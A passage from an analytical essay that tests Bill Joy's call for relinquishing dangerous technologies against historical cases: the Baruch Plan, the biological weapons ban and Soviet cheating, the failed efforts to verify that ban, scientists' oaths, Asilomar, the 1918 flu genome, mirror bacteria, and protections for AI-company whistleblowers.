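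Oppenheimer also blamed his own side. In 1948 he called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer", but he thought the Americans should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of arguing in a United Nations committee. That might have led to a better conversation, but it is hard to see it changing Stalin's mind. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 and more accommodating men had replaced him. They also admit that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy, so some doubt remains. On present evidence, Baruch made the plan easier to refuse but probably did not prevent an agreement.

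The episode complicates Joy's main lesson. Oppenheimer and the other consultants thought hard, wrote a detailed plan within a year of the first explosion and persuaded their own government to adopt most of it, but they could not persuade a rival state to want it. They also had an advantage that Joy's readers lacked, because everybody had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that such shocks are among the few things that make radical proposals politically possible.

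The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a weaker version of the Authority. It inspects civil nuclear plants but does not own them. The consultants had warned against relying on this arrangement, and they were partly right. India made its first nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, partly because of inspections. Joy went straight from the Baruch Plan to the arms race and left out this modest success.

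### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Unlike Szilard, the biologist Matthew Meselson had a politician who would act on his advice. Dyson (2005), in the email *biological warfare*, quoted remarks by Meselson that he dated to about 1962 or 1963. Meselson could see no legitimate reason for any nation to have biological weapons or even test them. He worried then that they might turn war from something with a clear end into something continuous. He pointed out that the United States had not yet put great wealth and talent into applying modern biology to war, and he wanted to keep it that way.

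Meselson's chance came when Nixon took office in 1969, because he was a friend and neighbour of Henry Kissinger, the new national security adviser. Freeman Dyson, who debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in January 2001, writes in The New York Review of Books that Meselson convinced Kissinger, and Kissinger convinced Nixon, that the American programme endangered the United States more than it endangered any enemy. Terrorists could plausibly get hold of some of the weapons, and it was hard to imagine when the country would use them.

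Biological weapons take days to disable anyone, and a change of wind or bright sunshine can ruin an attack. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an attack could still cover a very large area, but the weapons added little for a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads. They were also cheap to copy, so the United States was paying to develop methods that much poorer countries could then use against it. Joy gave this second reason clearly, citing a talk by Meselson.

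On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Dyson gives most of the credit to Meselson and Kissinger, but other pressures helped. Nixon's defence secretary had asked for a review of the whole subject, and the public was angry about chemical weapons after a nerve agent killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

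The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, in quantities that such work justifies. The Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any investigation of itself. Baruch had refused to accept a ban on the bomb without inspections or with a veto. American officials could accept those terms for biological weapons because they had already decided that the weapons were not worth having.

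### The Soviet programme

Joy called Nixon's decision a "shining example of relinquishment" and said the Convention embodied it. He did not mention that the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, had secretly expanded its programme after signing.

Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian maker of medicines. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites at its peak. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run. Such figures depend heavily on the memories of people who left the programme, but nobody seriously disputes that it was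 enormous.

The first public sign of the programme was an accident in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Meselson found that explanation plausible for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that year, and in 1994 they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Alibek published his memoir in 1999, so Joy could have read about all of this before he wrote his essay.

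Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped making biological weapons. Joy admired Nixon's decision because it was unilateral and set no conditions, but a suspicious rival could dismiss it for the same reasons. Nixon had no inspection system to prove that he meant what he said.

Dyson knew about the Soviet violation and still defended the Convention. He wrote that "we are far better off with it than without it", even if nobody can verify it and some countries break it. Without it, he argued, other governments would have no legal ground for complaint or preventive action if they discovered a weapons programme. Events from 1989 to 1992 partly support him. Britain and the United States could accuse Gorbachev of violating the treaty, and Yeltsin could present ending the programme as complying with it. But Dyson also thought it quite possible that Russia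 still had stockpiles, since it had never opened some of the old centres.

His argument holds only if the honest parties can do without the weapon. The United States had its nuclear arsenal to rely on, so it lost little when the Soviet Union cheated. A country that gave up a decisive weapon under an unverified treaty would take a much greater risk, and a company that gave up a profitable technology could lose its market to a rival that cheated.

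### The search for verification

Joy wrote that "a lot of relevant work" on verifying the Convention already existed. Diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a verification protocol since 1995. Under their draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to them and allowed investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, fifteen months after Joy's essay, the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. That December they proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

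The American objection was partly valid. In 1999 and 2000 a Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada out of ordinary commercial equipment to see whether the purchases would raise an alarm, and they did not. An inspector would have had little chance of finding such a plant in a country that wanted to hide it. But regular visits would at least have made a programme of 60,000 people harder to hide. By rejecting the draft without offering another binding system, the United States gave up that partial benefit.

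In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a new working group to consider ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification. They hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work.

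AI could help with part of the task by comparing scientific papers, equipment sales and satellite images with a government's declarations and flagging discrepancies. That would ease the shortage of expert inspectors that worried the consultants in 1946. It would be much less help in deciding whether a lawful vaccine laboratory also serves a weapons programme, and it cannot examine records that a government withholds. The disputes of 1946 and 2001 were largely about access, which governments would still have to grant.

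The working group was still meeting in December 2026. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban, AI Is Exposing*, writes that 189 countries belong to the Convention but no independent body inspects them. On 7 December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he added that it had no permanent body to assess new science. He also credited the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years, which is close to Dyson's view.

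### Giving up a weapon and giving up a technology

The biological weapons program that Nixon gave up belonged entirely to his government. The Army had little use for the weapons, and no company or patient depended on them. American scientists went on studying the same diseases for defence and medicine, because the Convention bans work for hostile purposes but doesn't restrict knowledge. Genetic engineering, which began soon after the Convention opened for signature, has since made biologists far more capable of producing a weapon, and the treaty was not meant to prevent that growth in capability.

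In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, but he died before a trial and some experts still doubt the case. If the FBI was right, the attack came out of the research that Nixon's policy had allowed to continue. Joy could reasonably take this as support for restricting knowledge as well as weapons. But that restriction would also have meant losing the vaccine research that protects people against natural anthrax and foreign attacks.

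Joy mentioned chemical weapons only in passing, but they are a better precedent for his proposal than biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, and the chemical industry helped design the rules despite having its own trade secrets to protect. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Some governments cheated, notably Syria's, but the treaty shows that companies will sometimes accept inspectors. Chemical weapons are also easier to control than the technologies that worried Joy, because a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a large stock of microbes can be grown from a tiny sample.

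Joy knew that his proposal would be harder to enforce. He wrote that relinquishing GNR technologies would require verification like that used for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale". It would have to cover cyberspace as well as laboratories, and people would lose some privacy and freedom of action. He also said that verification becomes harder in proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work, which is a serious problem for such thoroughly dual-use technologies.

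This concedes most of the practical case against him. Biological weapons had no verification regime to expand, and governments have failed to create one in the 25 years since. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had also explained why inspection alone would fail when peaceful and dangerous work look alike. They proposed that an international authority own the dangerous work, which required a scarce material and a small number of plants. Joy later moved slightly toward this approach. In a *Washington Post* article that Dyson quotes, he proposed to "internationalize control" of technologies too dangerous for the market. But he never identified anything in genetics or computing that such an authority could own and that dangerous work would depend on as bomb-making depended on uranium.

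## The duty of scientists and the proposed oath

Joy's remedy had to rest largely on the people who do the research, because there was no scarce material for an authority to own. He started with himself, writing that software is a tool and that as a toolbuilder he had to "struggle with the uses" people made of it. He had always believed that more reliable software would make the world safer and better. If he came to believe the opposite, he would be "morally obligated to stop this work", and he could now imagine that day coming.

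Joy's test is narrower than blaming inventors for every misuse. He said he felt responsible for the work he might yet do, not for what he had already done, and he judged work by whether it made the world better or worse overall. Because the test depends on what the toolmaker believes, it would by itself excuse anyone who never asked whether their work was harmful. Joy addressed this with a second duty, to do "more thinking up front". He was also impatient with colleagues who knew about the dangers and seemed to think knowing was enough.

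### Oppenheimer in 1945 and 1948

Joy quoted two remarks by Oppenheimer to show that he had changed his mind, but in context neither remark fits that account well. In Joy's account, Oppenheimer "stood firmly behind the scientific attitude" in November 1945, and by 1948 he was saying that physicists had known sin.

Shortly after resigning as laboratory director, Oppenheimer (1945) told the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, in *Farewell, Los Alamos*, that a scientist must believe in the value of knowledge and of the power it gives, and be "willing to take the consequences". He argued against secrecy, which he thought struck at the root of science. But he also called atomic weapons a very grave crisis and sketched an interim agreement between nations, with a joint atomic energy commission, exchanges of scientists and a rule that "no bombs be made". He closed by reminding his audience that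 they were "not only scientists" and that their deepest bonds were to other people.

Joy's quotation therefore makes Oppenheimer sound more complacent than he was. Joy did not quote a line from the same speech that would have supported his argument better. Oppenheimer said that the scientists had built the bomb because it was an "organic necessity", and that "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing", although Rotblat had stopped working on it ten months before the speech.

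The second remark comes from a lecture Oppenheimer gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1947 and published the next year. Time's *Science Expiation* reported it as a frank admission of guilt, and to some extent it was. Physicists had suggested the bomb, supported it and largely achieved it, and the physics had come "straight out of our laboratories and our journals".

In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) did not argue against the idea that scientists should take responsibility for the fruits of their work, but he thought it had been very ineffective and would necessarily remain so. He called it little more than "an exhortation to the man of learning to be properly uncomfortable". At worst, he thought, it gave scientists an excuse to meddle in matters they knew nothing about. He held that their true responsibility was to the integrity of their science,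 and warned that it would be "a tragic naivete" to expect this to keep anyone from misusing the results.

Oppenheimer felt the guilt that Joy wanted scientists to learn from, but expected little from the kind of remedy Joy later proposed. He had reason to be pessimistic, since he had just watched the plan for international control fail. He also argued that scientists cannot foresee what their research will produce, except knowledge. That may be true of a physicist studying cosmic rays, but everyone at Los Alamos who understood the project knew what it was for.

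### Responsibility for foreseeable harm

Percy Bridgman, who had taught Oppenheimer physics at Harvard, rejected even the idea that scientists should feel guilty. "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God," he told *Time* in 1948. "He put the facts there." That March, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed his essay on social responsibility in the same issue as Oppenheimer's lecture. Bridgman argued that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so that "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable".

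Bridgman's own conduct seems at odds with his essay. Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, shows that he asked for more intensive war work in 1942 and then measured how uranium and plutonium behave under very high pressure, which helped in the design of the implosion bomb. Jalloh reconciles this with the essay by arguing that Bridgman objected to duties that society imposes on scientists, not to those they take up freely. Bridgman also disliked oaths. When the Navy asked him to swear secrecy after his service in the First World War, he replied that he had already signed a pledge and that a gentleman did not expect to give his word of honour twice.

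Bridgman did care about catastrophic risks. In March 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the coming nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, worried that the argument against the ocean exploding might be weak. The explosion itself "would not very much affect a world of dead men". He worried more that if the public later learned scientists had taken such a chance, people might turn against science and suppress its freedom.

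The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) takes the opposite view in *The moral responsibilities of scientists*. She argues that scientists have extra duties, such as reporting data honestly, but still have the same general duties as everyone else, including taking care not to harm others by accident. In Upworthy Science's *Who’s Responsible If a Scientist’s Work Is Used for Harm?*, she says that people who fail to think about plausible unintended effects are negligent, and people who recognise them and do nothing are reckless.

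Douglas finds two arguments in Bridgman. The stronger one, that knowledge is worth any sacrifice, is very hard to defend. The weaker one is that moral responsibility for the consequences of their work would burden scientists too heavily, given how valuable their discoveries are. She answers that somebody has to carry the burden. If scientists refuse to consider the consequences, outsiders will have to do it, and scientists will lose the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect. This seems right. It also helps explain a change that Douglas (2021) describes in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*. Recent statements of scientists' duties treat responsibility as part of the freedom to do research, whereas most people in the later twentieth century saw the two as opposed.

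Douglas's standard supports Joy's demand for forethought, but it does not by itself justify relinquishment. A driver who knows that driving sometimes kills people is not reckless for setting out, though a drunk driver is. Similarly, a biologist who foresees possible misuse may only have to take precautions or warn others. To show that scientists had a duty to stop, Joy also had to show that the danger outweighed the benefits and that no precaution would reduce it enough. He argued this for whole fields, but Douglas's test works best on particular projects.

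### The oath and the appeal behind it

Joy's *Wired* essay proposed the oath as part of verification. Joy wrote that checking compliance would require scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, "resembling the Hippocratic oath", and to have the courage to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost". The idea has merit because the people who work in a laboratory often know whether it makes vaccines or weapons, even when an inspector may be unable to tell. Vladimir Pasechnik had shown this when he defected and told the British about Biopreparat.

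Joy presented the code as an answer to an appeal by Hans Bethe. In July 1995, for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Bethe called on scientists in all countries to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing "further nuclear weapons" and other weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995), the federation's president released the appeal at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima with the support of several Manhattan Project veterans, including Robert Wilson and Glenn Seaborg. Pugwash had considered such an appeal before but had never issued one. Some attendees remarked that scientists find it much easier to make demands of governments than of their colleagues.

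Joy's quotation leaves out the word "further", so Bethe seems to condemn past as well as future work on nuclear weapons. But Bethe still believed that the bombs of 1945 had saved Japanese lives by ending the war quickly. Rotblat told the same conference that making the bombs had been unnecessary, and he apologised to the Japanese people. The Federation's president stood up to object. Bethe and Rotblat could agree about what scientists should do next while disagreeing about the Manhattan Project, which suggests that Joy's oath depends less on his reading of that history than he thought.

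Bethe was also asking people to stop making weapons, while Joy wanted them to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Bethe moved a little in that direction in a 1997 letter to President Clinton, part of which the Acronym Institute reproduced. He wrote that he would not fund even "creative thought designed to produce new categories of nuclear weapons". But he was still objecting only to work intended to produce weapons, not to other research in physics.

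The oath owes more to Rotblat. Rotblat (1995), in *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, quoted Bethe's appeal in full that December, said that whistleblowing should become part of the scientist's ethos, and proposed a voluntary Hippocratic oath. He admitted that whistleblowers could suffer severe consequences, and gave the example of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper and was then serving an 18-year prison sentence. Rotblat had modest hopes for the oath. In a passage that Student Pugwash USA reprinted, he wrote that a pledge at graduation would have symbolic value and might get young scientists thinking about the wider issues.

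The American student branch of Pugwash had already written such an oath. Those who sign it promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. The first promise would not have applied to most of the people Joy worried about, because they intend no harm. The second would, but a signer could keep it by considering the implications briefly and then continuing the work.

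Joy tried to cover more. The New York Review of Books prints the list of first steps that he proposed in *The Washington Post*, drawing on the history of weapons of mass destruction:

1. Scientists, technologists and corporate leaders would vow to avoid work on actual and potential weapons of mass destruction.
2. An international body would publicly examine the dangers and ethics of new technologies.
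3. Stricter liability would make companies answer for the consequences of their products, through insurance.
4. International control would cover knowledge and technologies judged too dangerous for the market.
5. People would give up those so dangerous that nobody should ever have them.

The first step is difficult because the word "potential" is ambiguous. It could cover any work that somebody could conceivably turn into a weapon, which includes much of microbiology, or only work that leads directly to one, which very few scientists do. Doctors also have licensing boards that can end their careers, while computer scientists and most biologists have no such body.

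The third step conflicts with a footnote in Joy's essay. There he cited an argument that liability would not work for nanotechnology, because no company could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, and that only government regulation remained. Insurance could still help with smaller accidents, and an insurer's refusal to cover a project would be a useful warning. The second step is the least demanding and probably the most practical, because it needs no prior agreement about what to ban.

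### Would scientists' refusal make a difference?

When a scientist refuses dangerous work, someone else may simply do it, as apparently happened when Rotblat left Los Alamos. But in his Nobel lecture Rotblat quoted Lord Zuckerman, for many years the British government's chief scientific adviser, who believed that the arms race began in the laboratory, where technicians proposed new warheads that no commander had asked for. If he was right, a scientist who refused would sometimes have withheld the idea for a weapon as well as the work of building it. Refusal also has more effect when few people have the necessary skill. Against the lone attacker whom Joy feared, the promise to report matters more than the promise to refuse, because a colleague might notice what the attacker was doing.

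The biologist Lewis Wolpert, replying to Rotblat on the Nobel Prize website in 2002, thought the oath depended on foresight that scientists do not have. Biologists in the 1960s moved the nuclei of frog cells into eggs to find out whether genes switch off permanently as an embryo grows, and produced clones only incidentally. Douglas's standard is easy to apply to this case, since nobody can be negligent about an effect that no reasonable person would have expected. It is harder to apply when a danger is plausible but remote, as most of the dangers Joy described were in 2000.

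Wolpert also argued that scientists have no right to settle ethical questions for the public. He saw their special duty as making their knowledge and its possible applications public, so that elected governments can decide. This is a fair warning against letting experts use an oath to decide for everyone else. But his argument depends on publication being harmless, which Joy denied when he wrote of knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

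Employers and governments can also punish those who refuse, as some of Rotblat's colleagues had feared. The law professor John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that relinquishing artificial intelligence was unrealistic, partly because its military value would tempt states to continue. An oath does not change those incentives. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) similarly argues that ethical review of dual-use research should consider how institutions organise and reward the work, as well as what a researcher intends. Joy responded by asking for courage. Legal protection for whistleblowers would be more dependable, and he could have added it to his list.

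Kurzweil accepted much of this programme. He wanted professional guidelines, regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, and wrote that he and Joy differed only over the "granularity" of relinquishment. He favoured giving up particular designs within a field. Under one proposal, a nanomachine could copy itself only after fetching instructions from a secure central server, so its makers could stop it from replicating. Kurzweil conceded that this is impossible in biology, where every cell carries its own instructions. His narrower approach is more workable than Joy's, but it offers the least protection against engineered pathogens, the danger both men expected first.

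### Censorship and the gene-splicing moratorium

Dyson objected most to the last two items on Joy's list, which he called censorship of scientific inquiry. In The New York Review of Books, he compared them to the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England. In 1644, John Milton had asked Parliament to let books appear and to punish the harmful ones "thereafter". Dyson suggested replacing the word "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument.

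The comparison with books is weakest for the harms Joy fears most, such as an epidemic, because punishing the people responsible would not undo them. Dyson anticipated this objection and replied that people in 1644, after years of religious war, also thought the harm from books was lethal and irreversible. But a book has to persuade its readers before it can hurt anyone, and its opponents can publish a reply.

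Dyson's preferred model was the biologists' own moratorium on gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms. Biologists had developed the technique by 1973, though Dyson dated its discovery to 1975. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg called on scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced the pause with rules that matched containment to the risk. In 1976 the American government turned these into guidelines for the research it funded. Dyson wrote that the experiments had produced no serious health hazard in 25 years.

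Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can think early and act together, and Joy should have used it. It doesn't support the case against restraint in advance, because the biologists stopped before anyone had been hurt, and their rules banned the most dangerous experiments outright. Dyson was really defending restraint that scientists chose for themselves. The biologists' conditions were unusually favourable, because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and everyone expected to resume soon. The organisers also left biological warfare off the agenda. Asilomar showed how to manage accidents among people who wanted to be careful, but Joy was also worried about deliberate misuse.

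### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 American scientists announced they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. They put the full genome in a public database, as the journal *Science* required, and hoped it would help others recognise and resist the next pandemic.

Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus "extremely foolish". They argued that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb, and that the genome was more dangerous. Using it required no rare materials, and the virus could kill far more people. They wanted researchers to publish specific findings, such as which mutation made the virus so virulent, but to share the complete sequence only with scientists who gave security assurances.

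They also asked for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Five years earlier, Joy had used the Manhattan Project as an example of what goes wrong when brilliant people rush at a technical goal, but now he cited it as a model of urgency and public money. In 2000 he had also dismissed shields against genetic engineering. This does not quite contradict the later proposal, since a vaccine is much less likely to get out of control than a swarm of protective nanomachines. But if defences were worth a Manhattan Project, relinquishment was no longer the only realistic alternative. Building these defences would also require many more people to study dangerous viruses closely.

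The genome stayed public. A federal advisory board had reviewed the research before publication and supported it, and later that month the government put the reconstructed virus under its strictest rules for handling pathogens. Researchers later found that the vaccine for the 2009 influenza pandemic protected mice against the 1918 strain. Nobody is known to have used the sequence to cause harm. That is reassuring, but twenty years without known misuse is weak evidence of safety, since misuse would need to happen only once to cause harm.

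A proposal similar to Joy and Kurzweil's came up again in 2011, when the same board asked two teams to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed itself the next year, partly because officials had no workable way to give the details only to approved researchers, and both papers appeared in full. The idea was sensible, but it needed a system for sharing the details to be in place beforehand.

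### Later cases of restraint

Joy turned to investing in clean energy after 2005 and has not been prominent in later disputes of this kind. The closest anyone has come to his idea of relinquishment is probably a warning about mirror bacteria that 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024. These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody can make one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria, which might then spread through people, animals and plants. They wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and funders should not fund attempts to do so, unless strong evidence emerged that they were safe.

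Some of the authors had been working towards mirror life themselves, so they were giving up their own research. They also acted long before the last step, as Joy had hoped scientists would. But they had much less to lose than the people Joy was addressing. No company's income depended on whether the work continued, and simpler methods could serve most of the obvious uses of mirror bacteria. The authors also exempted mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs.

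Employees of AI companies face the commercial pressure that Joy described. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on such agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. That June a group of current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation.

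A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave them part of what they wanted. It bars the largest AI developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. Other engineers have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct and so may not protect someone who reports a dangerous system that is legal to build.
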